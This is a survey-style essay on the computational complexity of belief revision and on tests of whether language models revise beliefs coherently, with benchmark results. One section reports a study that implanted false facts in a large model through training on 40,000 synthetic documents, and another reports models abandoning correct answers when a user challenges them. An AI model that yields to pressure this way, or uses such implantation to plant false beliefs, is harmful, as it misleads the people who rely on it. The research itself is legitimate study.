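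An agent that revises repeatedly also has to store its plausibility ordering. Liberatore notes that the most compact of the common ways to do this is a sequence of lexicographic revisions, which is in effect the list of past messages. The agent can delete the oldest message if doing so leaves the ordering unchanged. For example, if the oldest message was d and a later one was not-d, the oldest is redundant, because any two worlds that agree on the later message also agree on the earlier one. Deciding whether the oldest message is redundant is coNP-complete even with only two messages. An agent that wants to count how many sources reported d has to keep the message even if it is redundant.

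### Horn rules

A Horn rule has the form "if a and b, then c". The Horn fragment also allows facts and prohibitions such as "not both a and b", but not alternatives such as "a or b". The meeting-room rule fits when split into three: if the door is unlocked and the projector works, the room is usable; if the room is usable, the door is unlocked; and if the room is usable, the projector works. Checking whether a set of Horn formulas is satisfiable takes only polynomial time. An algorithm applies the rules to the facts until nothing new follows, then checks whether the result violates a prohibition.

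When the formulas are Horn, base revision with a strict ranking of entries also becomes polynomial, since each of its questions does. The complexity of Satoh's operator drops from Π₂ᵖ to coNP. Creignou and colleagues prove that Dalal's operator remains Θ₂ᵖ-complete, even if no clause has more than two parts. Dalal's operator is therefore harder than Satoh's for Horn formulas, although it is easier in general. This is because Horn rules can't express the counter in the binary search for Dalal's operator, but they can express the check for Satoh's, which only requires two worlds to agree on certain statements.

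Horn formulas also can't always express the result of a revision. When the booking agent learns not-u with the rule fixed, it should end up with the worlds 100 and 010. But a Horn formula that is true in two worlds is also true in their intersection, the world where only the atoms true in both are true. This holds for the rule "if a and b, then c" because if a and b are true in the intersection, they are true in both original worlds, so c is true in both and therefore in the intersection. Any Horn formula that allows 100 and 010 must also allow 000, where both the door and the projector have failed.

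*Merging in the Horn Fragment* (Haret, Rümmele and Woltran, 2015) gives the same kind of example for merging. *Belief merging within fragments of propositional logic* (Creignou, Papini and colleagues, 2014) compares several ways to force the result back into the fragment. If the agent adds the missing world, it no longer believes that at least one of the door and the projector is in order. If it instead picks a single world by a fixed ranking, it concludes without evidence which of the two is faulty. All such repairs preserve postulates IC0 to IC3, but not always the others.

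Haret and colleagues instead allow only rankings whose results can be expressed as Horn formulas, and construct a merging operator that satisfies all the postulates. They also had to add a postulate, because the usual proof that a ranking is transitive relies on formulas that are true in exactly two worlds, and some pairs, such as 100 and 010, have no such Horn formula. Without the extra postulate, an operator could satisfy IC0 to IC8 and still rank worlds in a cycle.

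### Short messages and simple facts

An agent usually has a large memory and receives short messages. In *On the Parameterized Complexity of Belief Revision*, Pfandler, Rümmele and colleagues study Satoh's operator and look for cases where the running time is exponential only in some small number and polynomial in everything else.

One such number is how many basic statements appear in both the old beliefs and the message. If a statement appears in only one of them, the two worlds can always agree on it, so a minimal change involves only shared statements. If a memory with 10,000 statements shares three with the message, there are eight possible sets of changes to try. Checking each set still requires answering satisfiability questions, so the method is efficient only if those are easy too. Protected rules also count as part of the message, so an agent with hundreds of them may lose the advantage.

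Another number measures how far a base is from being Horn. If fixing the values of ten statements turns the rest of the base into Horn rules, an algorithm can try all 1,024 combinations. This method is efficient if the message also contains few basic statements.

Treewidth measures how far the network of connections between statements and clauses is from a tree. Revision is tractable if the combined network of the old beliefs, the message and the question has low treewidth. Low treewidth in the beliefs and the message separately isn't enough, because two simple networks can form a complicated one when they share statements.

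Restricting the agent to simple facts, as Kumiho does, makes revision trivial, but the agent then misses every conflict that depends on a rule. The messages must be restricted too. Konieczny and colleagues point out that Dalal's revision is Θ₂ᵖ-hard even if the old beliefs are a list of basic statements, as in the booking agent's case, because the new statement can still be complicated.

An agent can also save work by searching only the records connected to the message. If its beliefs split into unrelated groups of 20 basic statements, each group has about a million worlds. Dalal's operator satisfies Parikh's relevance condition, so when a message is about one group, searching only that group gives the same result as searching the whole memory.

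### Preparing answers and stopping early

An agent can compile its beliefs, which means processing them in advance so that it can answer later questions quickly. This works well for a belief base that stays the same while many people query it. An agent that keeps revising its beliefs has to repeat at least part of the work after each change, and the compiled base may be extremely long.

An anytime algorithm gives a usable answer whenever someone stops it. Binary search for Dalal's distance can work this way. If the agent has found only that the minimum distance is at most 3, it can keep every s-world within distance 3. These include all the worlds the exact method would keep, so every conclusion the agent draws also follows from the exact method, but it may miss some conclusions. For example, the booking agent would not conclude that at least one of the door and the projector is in order.

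Stopping early can also violate the vacuity postulate, because the agent may give up beliefs that don't conflict with the message. To prevent this, the agent can first check whether the distance is 0. Almeida and Casals report that the relationship between approximation and the AGM guarantees is still poorly understood in general.

### The cost of four-valued inference

In Belnap's four-valued logic, some inferences can be checked without answering any satisfiability questions. If the base and the conclusion consist of clauses ("or" statements whose parts are basic statements or their negations), a clause follows from the base exactly when it contains every part of some clause in the base. For example, "d or x" follows from d.

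Because support for d and support for not-d are independent, a clause follows from the base only if it contains every part of some clause in the base. Otherwise, each clause in the base has a part that the conclusion lacks, and one can make all those parts at least true without making any part of the conclusion at least true. The base is then at least true and the conclusion isn't. An algorithm therefore only has to compare lists, which takes polynomial time. LP is almost as simple, except that a clause containing both a statement and its negation always follows. In exchange for this speed, the agent gives up disjunctive syllogism.

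Questions outside this form can still be hard. In LP, a base implies that at least one basic statement is a glut exactly when the base is classically inconsistent, so this question is as hard as classical inference. Logics that minimize gluts to recover classical inferences must again search for a minimum. Inference under Rescher and Manor's cautious rule, which accepts what follows from every maximal consistent subset, is Π₂ᵖ-complete. The rule is the same as base revision by a logical truth, the case Nebel uses to prove hardness.

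### What satisfiability solvers can do

These results describe the hardest inputs of each length, and many inputs are far easier. Satisfiability solvers routinely handle hardware and software verification problems with hundreds of thousands of basic statements. For 500,000 statements, Dalal's operator takes about 20 solver calls, though the counter makes each call harder. Worst-case complexity alone doesn't establish Almeida and Casals's conclusion that exact revision is infeasible for large-scale applications.

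Small inputs can also be too hard for solvers. Suppose a booking agent must place 21 simultaneous meetings in 20 rooms, with at most one meeting per room. This is obviously impossible, and the usual encoding has only 420 basic statements. But the time standard solvers need to prove it impossible grows exponentially with the number of rooms, unless someone adds a method for counting or exploiting symmetry.

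Pfandler and colleagues cite COBA 2.0, a 2007 belief change system that uses satisfiability solvers, as evidence that using these solvers is promising. Their own results bound the number of solver calls but not the time each call takes, so they don't show how large a belief base such a system can handle.

For harder operators, a program can use quantified Boolean formulas, which can express that for every value of some statements there is a suitable value of others. Delgrande, Schaub and colleagues encode revision and contraction this way in *On Computing Belief Change Operations using Quantified Boolean Formulas*. A single solver call can then answer a Π₂ᵖ question, but solvers for these formulas generally handle smaller inputs. Nebel notes that exhaustive search solves every problem in the polynomial hierarchy in exponential time, so the worst case for base revision is probably no worse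 than for ordinary classical proof.

### Turning messages into formulas

All these results assume that the agent already has formulas. An agent that reads English must first recognize that "the projector is dead" means not-p. If it creates a new basic statement instead, a solver will correctly report that the formulas are consistent, and the agent will miss the conflict.

The agent could also skip the formulas and have a language model compare the messages directly. But 10,000 records form about 50 million pairs, so the agent needs some way to select which pairs to compare. Comparing pairs also can't reveal the conflict among d, p, the rule and not-u, since any three of these are consistent.

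Translating each message into a formula once takes work that grows linearly with the number of messages, which is low by the standards of complexity theory. For an agent built on a language model, though, the translation is probably a larger source of error than the solving, because a solver can't check whether a formula means what the sender meant.

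## Whether the postulates can be applied to a language model

The booking agent's beliefs have so far been whatever its designer wrote down. A language model has no such list, so anyone who wants to know what it believes has to infer this from its answers or its internal numbers. The case for holding it to norms of belief change has three steps:

1. Some of the model's internal states are beliefs.
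2. Beliefs ought to be coherent.
3. So when the model receives new information, it ought to revise its beliefs rationally.

In *Are language models rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) accept the first two steps for some models but reject the third for current models.

### Beliefs and coherence

Hofweber and colleagues identify beliefs by their standard of correctness. A false belief is defective because it is false, but nothing is wrong with falsely imagining that one is a head chef. If a model was trained only to predict text, its internal states are good or bad according to how well they predict it. These states aren't beliefs, because a false picture of the world would be an improvement if it predicted the text better. Further training in which human raters reward true answers can change this by making truth part of what the states are for. Hofweber and colleagues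 acknowledge that raters reward what they think is true, but note that human perception raises a similar problem.

Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, raise two more doubts. A model trained on the writing of many people may simulate those people instead of having views of its own. Or it may be more like a database, in which case its builders are to blame for any inconsistency. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that models' beliefs depend on context far more than those of humans or animals, and that models readily take a description of a situation as a cue to play a role.

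Another test is whether attributing beliefs to a model helps predict what it does. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, gave models 16 prompts about each case, for example whether to test a patient for kidney disease. They tried to predict some of the answers from a single number inferred from the others. For the most capable models, the predictions usually ranked cases in the right order 80% to 95% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. Weaker models were much less predictable. This supports the first step for capable models and simple decisions, but it doesn't show that the models ought to be coherent.

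On the second step, Hofweber and colleagues again distinguish models that aim at truth from models that only predict text. A model that aims at truth has a reason to avoid contradictions, because contradictory beliefs can't all be true. Predicting text provides no such reason, because text on the internet contradicts itself.

They extend this to degrees of belief, or credences. Ask the model "Is it the case that s?" and add up the probabilities it gives to all forms of yes and all forms of no:

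credence in s = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

If a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.6, "no" 0.2 and evasive replies the rest, its credence is 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75. Suppose a model has credence 0.6 in d, that the door is unlocked, and also 0.6 in not-d. We can measure its inaccuracy by adding up the squared distance of each credence from the truth (1 for true, 0 for false). The total is 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52 whichever statement is true. Credences of 0.5 in each would total 0.50, so they are more accurate either way. James Joyce proved in 1998 that for any credences that break the laws of probability, there are others that obey them and are more accurate whatever the facts.

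Hofweber and colleagues reject the third step because they find it unclear what would count as evidence for a model that doesn't perceive anything. Retraining changes a model's beliefs from outside, without the model responding to reasons. They require only that the beliefs be coherent afterward. This seems too cautious for an agent that uses tools. They count perception and communication as sources of evidence for people, and a booking agent that tries the door or reads the caretaker's message has something close to both. Many postulates also compare how an agent would react to different messages, and the agent has all those dispositions at the same time. If coherence at a single moment covers these dispositions, it already covers much of AGM.

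### Weights, context and memory

*Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) points out that an agent's beliefs may be spread over stored memory, retrieved text, summaries and the model's parameters. For belief change, there are three places to consider: the weights, which are the numbers set by training; the context, which is the text the model is currently reading; and any external memory. The three operations look different in each:

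| | Expansion | Contraction | Revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Training adds a fact on which the model had no view, and its consequences | The model stops asserting a fact, doesn't deny it, and can't deduce it from what it still believes | Training replaces a fact, and whatever depended on it changes too |
| Context | A message adds to the earlier text without contradicting it | Someone withdraws a statement, and the model stops relying on it | A message contradicts the earlier text, and the model accepts it and drops what conflicts |
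| External memory | The program stores a record that conflicts with no other | The program withdraws a record and enough others that it no longer follows | The program stores a record and withdraws enough old ones to stay consistent |

The hard part of contracting a belief stored in a model's weights is preventing the model from deducing it again from what remains. *ThinkEval* (2025) calls an edit deep up to n steps if no chain of n or fewer reasoning steps leads back to the old fact. The success postulate for contraction covers chains of any length.

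A statement withdrawn in a language model's context remains in the text the model reads. Park, Lim and Choi (2026), in *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, told models to choose the candidate with priority or, if nobody had priority, the one with the highest score. If candidate B had both, B was still the right choice after the researchers withdrew B's priority, but ten models answering without reasoning chose correctly in only 46.7% of such cases. They were right 93.1% of the time when the withdrawal should have changed the answer. Many seem to have abandoned a conclusion because they lost one reason for it, even though another remained. Doyle's truth maintenance system avoids this mistake by checking for other support.

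External memory fits the theory best because a program can list its contents. *Knowledge Pull Requests for Continual Document Authoring* (2026) argues that a belief base suits documents better than a belief set, since no document contains everything it implies. StateGraph, the memory system in *A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not* (2026), changes a record's status, keeps the old version with its source, and then checks the records that depended on the changed one.

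The three places can disagree. If the memory contains u, that the room is usable, and the latest message contains not-u, each is consistent on its own, but together they are inconsistent. Before any postulate applies, someone has to decide which of the three places make up K, the agent's belief set. Even the same weights can yield different beliefs. When Smolin and Wilder had models reason about a case several times, about half the variation in the probabilities the models then reported depended on which piece of reasoning came first.

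### Editing the weights

Model editing changes a model's weights so that it gives a new answer about a particular fact, such as the title of Beyoncé's latest album. Hase and colleagues treat it as belief revision and list twelve problems, some of them inherited from earlier work on belief revision. If a model learns that Obama and Trudeau are compatriots, it could conclude that both are American or that both are Canadian, and neither logic nor the edit determines which. The right conclusion also depends on the model's other beliefs, which editors rarely check. An edit such as "The Space Needle is in London" comes without a source, so it's unclear whether the model should accept it. Editors may want even absurd edits to work, but nobody knows what else would be true if the moon were made of cheese. Keeping beliefs coherent also takes computation that an agent could use for other goals.

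Benchmarks have other problems. Their designers have to decide, for example, how much more likely a new species is to be venomous once the model learns that it is a vertebrate. Many test statements are vague, such as "half of Americans are living paycheck to paycheck". Most tests also replace true answers with false ones, although in practice the aim is usually to correct errors.

Hase and colleagues note that training on fixed text never teaches a model to revise its beliefs, so a little more of the same training may not teach it either. A model can express 80% confidence by giving an answer a probability of 0.8 or by adding "I am 80% sure", and an edit may change only one of these.

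To have a definite standard for judging edits, they generated 204 million tokens of text about an artificial world in which, for instance, a person's likely occupation depends on where they studied. They trained a small model on this text and calculated what an ideal Bayesian agent would believe after each edit. In one case, they changed where Grace Stone Coates had studied, which should have changed her most likely occupation from Hollywood producer to politician.

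The edited model gave the new fact every time, and its answers about other people hardly changed. But when a second fact about the same person should also have changed, its accuracy on that fact fell from 97% to 1%. The booking agent made a similar mistake when it changed only u and broke the rule about the room.

The model had only 83 million parameters and apparently hadn't learned what "not" and "or" mean even before the edits, so larger models may do better. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted false facts in a model with 70 billion parameters, including that cakes should bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. Edits aimed at specific parts of the network generalized poorly, but training on 40,000 artificial documents that treated the false fact as true often worked. The model used the fact when it wrote code for a smart oven, and it usually kept asserting such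 facts even when told that its training had included something false. The documents were based on detailed descriptions that included implications of the fact, so they supplied some of the revisions that the model would otherwise have had to work out itself.

The method was less reliable for claims that contradict basic science. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law in physics problems, but called it false when asked to criticize a text that stated it. *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) reports that several conventional editing methods generalized unexpectedly when applied to the latest models in ordinary chat. The 1% figure therefore comes from one method applied to one small model and isn't a limit on editing.

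### Turning postulates into prompts

Revision is easier to test in context, because the prompt can state the starting beliefs. In the table below, R stands for "The room is usable exactly when the door is unlocked and the projector works." Each prompt starts a new conversation, and the allowed answers are "yes", "no" and "can't tell".

| Postulate | First prompt | Second prompt | Answers that violate it |
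|---|---|---|---|
| Success | The door is unlocked. The projector works. R. Is the room usable? | The door is unlocked. The projector works. R. You then learn that the room is not usable. Is the room usable? | Anything but "no" to the second |
| Inclusion | R. The door is unlocked. Is the room usable? | R. You then learn that the door is unlocked. Is the room usable? | "Yes" or "no" to the second |
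| Vacuity | The door is unlocked. R. Is the room usable? | The door is unlocked. R. You then learn that the room is not usable. Does the projector work? | Anything but "no" to the second |
| Extensionality | The door is unlocked. The projector works. R. You then learn that the door is locked or the projector is broken. Does the projector work? | The same, but you learn that it is false that the door is unlocked and the projector works. | Different answers |
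| DP2 | The door is unlocked or the projector works. You then learn that the door is locked. Does the projector work? | The same, but before learning that the door is locked, you learn that it is unlocked. | Different answers |

In the first three rows, the first prompt is a control. For success, it checks that the model initially believed that the room is usable. For inclusion, it checks that the model infers what follows from the two statements when given both at once. For vacuity, the right answer is "can't tell", which shows that the message doesn't conflict with anything.

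Each prompt should also say that nothing in the room has changed in the meantime. Otherwise, a model could reasonably take the second DP2 prompt to mean that someone has just locked the door. It would then be performing an update, and "can't tell" would be the right answer.

A model violates a postulate if it gives even one wrong answer, but right answers show only that it passed the cases tested, so *AGM-Bench* uses 2,400 artificial scenarios. They cover six postulates for one-step revision and the postulates of Darwiche and Pearl. *AGM-Bench* describes inclusion as minimal change, but inclusion limits only what an agent adds to its beliefs. It also adds "preservation", which means that unrelated beliefs stay stable. However, a model that loses unrelated beliefs when new information contradicts what it believes violates Parikh's relevance condition, not AGM.

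### What can spoil a test

A wrong answer may come from poor deduction instead of poor revision. If a model accepts all the statements in the vacuity test but can't tell whether the projector works, the tester should give it the same statements as a single list. If it still fails, the problem is its deduction. The result may also depend on whether the model can reason in writing before it answers. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, found that recent models calculated simple Bayesian updates badly without written reasoning and almost exactly with it.

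Random variation in a model's answers can also look like a violation. Suppose a model answers "yes" 80% of the time to both extensionality prompts and "no" otherwise. If the tester runs each prompt once, the two answers will differ 32% of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2), even though the wording has no effect. The tester needs to repeat each prompt and compare how often each answer occurs.

The results also depend on whether the questions are asked in the same conversation. Filbry and colleagues asked models for probabilities of related future events. In separate chats, nearly every combination of model and probability rule had violations in more than half the scenarios. In a single chat, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma 4 31B. A model that can see its earlier answers can make later ones fit, so the single chat tests whether it can keep its answers coherent.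 Using separate chats removes that help and tests whether the model had coherent views to begin with.

A model may also have good reason to doubt a message. If it replies that the reports about the room conflict, it violates the success postulate but may be right. The tester can add that the message is certainly true, but the test then partly measures whether the model follows instructions. Similarly, a prompt that assigns beliefs to the model may lead it to play a character. Its answers would then show whether it knows how a rational agent revises beliefs, rather than how it revises its own.

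The postulates allow more than one right answer to some questions. In the extensionality test, a model may blame the door, blame the projector or say that it can't tell, as long as it gives the same answer for both wordings. A benchmark that accepts only one of these answers is testing for an unstated plausibility ordering.

The tester can instead find out how the model itself ranks the worlds by plausibility. With R fixed and a starting belief in 111, the other permitted worlds are 100, 010 and 000. For each pair of these, the tester gives the model a prompt stating that one of the two is the real world. The one the model picks is the one it ranks as more plausible. If it picks 100 over 010, 010 over 000 and 000 over 100, no ordering fits its answers, and it violates superexpansion or subexpansion.

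Finally, a model's answers may not match its internal state. *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (2026) describes a guessing game in which a model secretly picks an item and answers questions about it. Its internal state can drift to another item while its answers remain consistent with each other. Hofweber and colleagues say the credence formula fails for a model that can lie, so it doesn't solve this problem. Direct measurements are also hard to interpret. Slocum and colleagues could distinguish most implanted facts from true ones by the model's internal activity, but caution that this doesn't necessarily mean the model disbelieved the implanted facts. *Illusions of Confidence?* (2026) suggests checking whether a model also gets neighboring facts right, which at least doesn't rely on a single answer.

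Hofweber and colleagues point out that a genuine inconsistency has two possible explanations when a model is trained first on contradictory text and then for truthfulness. The model may be failing at coherence, or it may be succeeding at reproducing the text. To tell which, researchers would have to train a model on text whose consistency they control. A model's failure to satisfy a postulate also doesn't refute the postulate. Camargo (2026) notes in *Study on Quantitative Dynamic Epistemic Logic for Belief Revision* that AGM describes rational revision, so real cases that depart from it don't invalidate it. That reply applies when an agent breaks a postulate, but it doesn't address cases such as Cleopatra's children, where following the postulate seems to be the mistake.

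### Postulates or probabilities

A postulate is either satisfied or violated, whereas probabilities can show how far a model falls short. Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, compared the updates that models made with the updates that their own probabilities required. For example, a speaker's favorite author is either Shakespeare or Jane Austen, and the speaker says "I prefer reading social observers". By Bayes' theorem, the log odds of Austen against Shakespeare should change by

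log [P(remark, if Austen) / P(remark, if Shakespeare)]

In a 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5, about three quarters of the updates went in the right direction, but they grew only about half as fast as they should have. A yes-or-no test would not detect this slow growth. However, the models in this study were trained only to predict text, so on Hofweber and colleagues' account they had no beliefs, and the test measured how coherently they predict text.

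Some probabilistic tests don't need an answer key. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) discusses the martingale property, by which a Bayesian agent's present probability equals the average of the probabilities it expects to have after the next observation, weighted by how likely each is. If the booking agent is 70% sure that the door is unlocked, it can expect a call to Ana to leave it 90% or 50% sure with equal chance, because these average 70%. If it expects 90% or 60% with equal chance, the average is 75%, so it should already be 75% sure. In earlier experiments, language models violated this property.

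But Bayesian updating needs a probability for every message under every possibility, and few real messages come with one. Hase and colleagues had to create an artificial world to get these numbers, and still had to decide how many observations each edit counted as. The postulates need only logic, and they also cover messages that contradict something the agent was certain of, where conditioning is undefined.

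The same answers can also meet one of the two standards and fail the other. A model with coherent probabilities that says "yes" only above a fixed threshold may say "yes" to d and to p but not to "d and p", and so fail the closure postulate. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) makes the converse point that an agent can truthfully hold beliefs and act on them even if those beliefs don't form a valid probability distribution.

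The postulates are therefore the better test when the prompt states every premise and the rules have no exceptions, as with R. Most connections between facts stored in the model's weights are matters of degree. For example, the university a person attended makes some occupations more likely than others. A test of these connections needs probabilities to detect whether the model has revised its beliefs by the right amount.

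## What tests of language models have found and how far training helps

The seven leading models tested in *AGM-Bench* usually accepted a new statement and kept their beliefs consistent, as the success and consistency postulates require. They did worse at leaving other beliefs unchanged, and all of them systematically violated what the benchmark calls inclusion and preservation.

High scores on success and consistency mean little by themselves, because an agent that forgets everything it believed and accepts only the latest message gets full marks on both, unless the message contradicts itself. The preservation failures are more informative because they show models losing beliefs unrelated to the message. The inclusion failures are harder to interpret because *AGM-Bench*, like Almeida and Casals, treats inclusion as minimal change. That condition is stronger than AGM's, so some of these failures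 may not violate AGM's inclusion postulate.

When messages arrived in sequence, the models kept relying on information that a later message had retracted, and gave up beliefs that the new evidence didn't affect. Two models trained to reason at length, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, did better than ordinary chat models on a single revision, but their scores fell faster as revisions accumulated. They didn't necessarily end up behind, since they started from a higher score. Some decline is also expected. If a model gets each revision right 90% of the time and never recovers from a mistake, it finishes only 59% of five-message sequences correctly.

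### Keeping an answer and changing it

Earlier benchmarks scored these two abilities separately. Belief-R, the dataset in *Belief Revision* (2024), has about 2,000 items. A model draws a conclusion, receives a further premise and answers again. It gets one score for items where it should change its conclusion and another for items where it should keep it. The models tested, which included GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, generally struggled to revise appropriately. *ReviseQA* (Helwe, AlRashed and Orabona, 2025) uses logic problems in which premises are added and removed over several turns of a conversation.

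Dhanda (2026), in *DeltaLogic*, made one small edit to the premises of a logic problem and asked the same question again. The edit could add support for the conclusion, add a fact that defeats it, remove its support or add something irrelevant. Four small models chose between "true", "false" and "uncertain" without any written reasoning. The last column covers only cases where the first answer was right and should then have changed:

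| Model | Problems | Right before the edit | Right after | Kept an outdated answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 30 | 30% | 40% | 40% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 30 | 67% | 47% | 60% |
| Qwen3-4B | 20 | 65% | 45% | 60% |
| Phi-4-mini | 20 | 95% | 85% | 20% |

The smallest model answered "uncertain" after every edit, so its improvement isn't real. Qwen3-1.7B was always right when the edit added support and always wrong when it removed support or added a defeating fact. With only 20 or 30 problems per model, the exact percentages are unreliable, but chance is unlikely to explain a split between all right and all wrong.

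### Withdrawing one of two reasons

In both *ReviseQA* and *DeltaLogic*, removing support always changes the right answer. A model could therefore pass those items by dropping its conclusion whenever a premise disappears. Park and colleagues closed this loophole by including cases where another reason for the same answer remains. In their simplest task, choosing a candidate by priority or else by score, candidate A might start with priority, which a message then withdraws:

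| | Scores of A, B and C | Right answer before | Right answer after |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer should stay | 9, 7, 5 | A | A |
| The answer should change | 7, 9, 5 | A | B |

The other three tasks adapt existing benchmarks. In bAbI, the model works out where a person is from reports of their movements. FOLIO and ProofWriter are logic problems in English. These are the average scores of ten open-weight models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, first when they gave only an answer and then when they wrote a brief explanation before it:

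| Task | Right before the withdrawal | Should stay: answer only | Should stay: with reasoning | Should change: answer only | Should change: with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 100.0% | 46.7% | 74.5% | 93.1% | 91.8% |
| bAbI | 76.1% | 64.5% | 79.8% | 56.4% | 80.1% |
| FOLIO | 63.1% | 30.9% | 53.5% | 81.3% | 80.9% |
| ProofWriter | 52.7% | 28.6% | 41.2% | 42.3% | 58.4% |

The candidate task gives the clearest evidence about revision, because every model did it almost perfectly before the withdrawal. On ProofWriter, the models got nearly half the original questions wrong, so many of their later errors probably come from poor deduction rather than poor revision.

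The average of 46.7% also combines very different results from individual models. Without written reasoning, Qwen3-32B kept the right candidate 97.8% of the time and Llama-3.1-8B 91.1%, while Qwen3-14B did so 17.1% of the time and the two OLMo models less than 1%. Brief written reasoning raised Qwen3-14B to 97.5% but Mistral-7B only from 5.4% to 9.0%. Some language models can therefore keep a conclusion that still has support, at least when the rule is this simple.

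The models' written explanations show what went wrong. In one case, candidate S lost priority but still had the highest score, 837. Two Gemma models correctly stated that the highest score now decides, but then chose X, which scored 774. They had removed S from the comparison instead of removing only its priority. In a ProofWriter case, Qwen3-32B noted that the remaining facts and rules no longer implied a statement, but then called the statement false. The right answer was "unknown", so the model had confused contraction with revision.

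Dhanda found models that kept outdated answers, and Park and colleagues found models that gave up good ones. Qwen3-4B, which was tested in both studies, made both errors. In Park and colleagues' study, when it answered without reasoning, it always switched to the new candidate when it should have, but kept the old one in only 29.2% of the cases where that was right. In Dhanda's study, it changed its answer on ProofWriter in only 15.4% of the cases that called for a change. So a model's tendency to keep or change its answers isn't fixed, and results on one kind of problem are a poor guide to results on another.

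### Updating probabilities

In *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models* (2025), Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues tested seven models on 767 medical records. They showed a model some of a patient's measurements and recorded the probability it gave that the patient had diabetes, then revealed the remaining measurements and recorded the probability again. They also asked the model how likely the remaining measurements were for a patient with diabetes and for one without. By Bayes' theorem, these two likelihoods and the first probability determine what the second probability should have been.

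The typical gap (root-mean-square difference) ranged from about 24 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B to 50 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Part of it may come from the likelihoods, because it's hard to say how probable a particular blood-sugar reading is. But that can't explain why, for every model except GPT-4o, the probability based on the full record predicted the diagnosis worse than the one based on part of it. However, the models answered with a single letter, without the written reasoning that Filbry and colleagues found recent models need even for simple Bayesian calculations.

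Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *BayesBench*, followed seven Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, as evidence accumulated over a conversation. In the simplest of their four settings, a model sees up to 100 flips of a biased coin and predicts the next one. If every bias is equally likely at the start, the correct probability of heads is

(heads so far + 1) / (flips so far + 2)

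After 15 heads in 20 flips, this gives 16/22, or about 73%. Small models' estimates often stayed too close to 50%. Larger models told the coins apart better, but their estimates often went too far toward 0% or 100%.

Samanta and colleagues conclude that larger models overreact to the evidence, but the wording of the prompt may partly explain this result. The prompt asks the model to predict the next flip, with heads and tails as the options, and the study treats the model's probability for the word "heads" as its belief about the coin. For a coin that lands heads 73% of the time, the best single prediction is always heads. A model that has learned to pick the best option will therefore put nearly all its probability on heads, even if it has estimated the coin's bias well.

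The same problem could affect their second setting, where a model sees 50 film ratings from one user, works out which of four types the user belongs to and predicts a rating for another film. The distance from the correct probabilities runs from 0 for a perfect match to 100 for no overlap:

| Model | Distance for the user's type | Distance for the new rating |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 61.4 | 28.1 |
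| Llama 70B | 45.4 | 53.0 |
| Qwen 3B | 61.3 | 36.7 |
| Qwen 32B | 47.3 | 65.7 |

The larger models were better at identifying the user's type but gave worse probabilities for the rating. Some of the gap between their probabilities and those from the Bayesian calculation was unavoidable, because the prompt gave only each type's average rating for a film, while the calculation used the full spread of ratings. When Samanta and colleagues asked each model to predict the rating assuming the user was of the type it thought most likely, several models improved, which suggests that models don't always use what they have inferred about the user.

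The other two settings compare reading evidence with discussing it. In one, models read 100 Reddit posts and judged whether each poster had behaved badly. When a simulated poster told them the same facts in conversation, they were less inclined to blame that person, especially early on. In the other, models judged how urgent a patient's symptoms were, and conversation lowered the probability of the correct urgency level for five of the seven models. In an active conversation, a model's own replies become part of what it reads next, so a sympathetic early reply may influence its later judgments.

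Models also did worse over long interactions in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026), where they played repeated games and had to infer their opponent's type. Their updates correlated fairly well with ideal Bayesian updates at first, but less well as play went on. Random variation alone would lower the correlation somewhat in later rounds, because ideal updates shrink once the evidence is nearly conclusive.

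### Whether models act on what they say they believe

Pal and colleagues also asked their models for probabilities on 366 open questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, then showed each model the market's probability and asked it to bet. A model whose probability is 35% should bet on yes when the market's is 25%. No model chose the side favored by its own probability more than 79% of the time in any setting, and the GPT models chose the opposite side in most cases. GPT-4o and both Gemini 2.5 models placed perfect bets on a fair coin, which shows that they could do the task.

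The market's probability is evidence, so a model could reasonably move its estimate toward 25% after seeing it. That should make the bet smaller but not reverse it. A likelier explanation for a reversal is that the model reasoned through the question again before betting and reached a different estimate, as often happened in the tests by Smolin and Wilder. If a model's estimate is close to the market's, a small shift is enough to reverse the bet.

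In a third test, the models answered a question and were then told that they were wrong or that the user had doubts. An agent with a plausibility ordering gives up its least firm beliefs first, so a model should hold most firmly to the answers it is most confident in. Pal and colleagues measured this with a rank correlation, where 1 means that a model always holds more firmly to answers it is more confident in. GPT-4o mini scored 0.88, GPT-4o 0.84, Gemini 2.5 Flash 0.56 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.44. On 1,000 school mathematics problems, Gemini 2.5 Pro got about 98% right. When challenged, it gave up all 19 of its wrong answers, but also roughly 200 right ones, about a fifth of the total it had right.

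Newer models seem to act more consistently. Smolin and Wilder tested models as recent as GPT-5.6 Terra. For the best of them, a single stated probability predicted the model's other answers over 90% as well as all the remaining answers together did. They also described the same decision in three ways: as a bet, as a probability threshold and as a choice between two kinds of error. Weaker models often required more certainty to bet, but the strongest model decided almost the same way each time. This suggests that the mismatch Pal and colleagues found partly reflects older models. Smolin and Wilder didn't test how beliefs change with new evidence.

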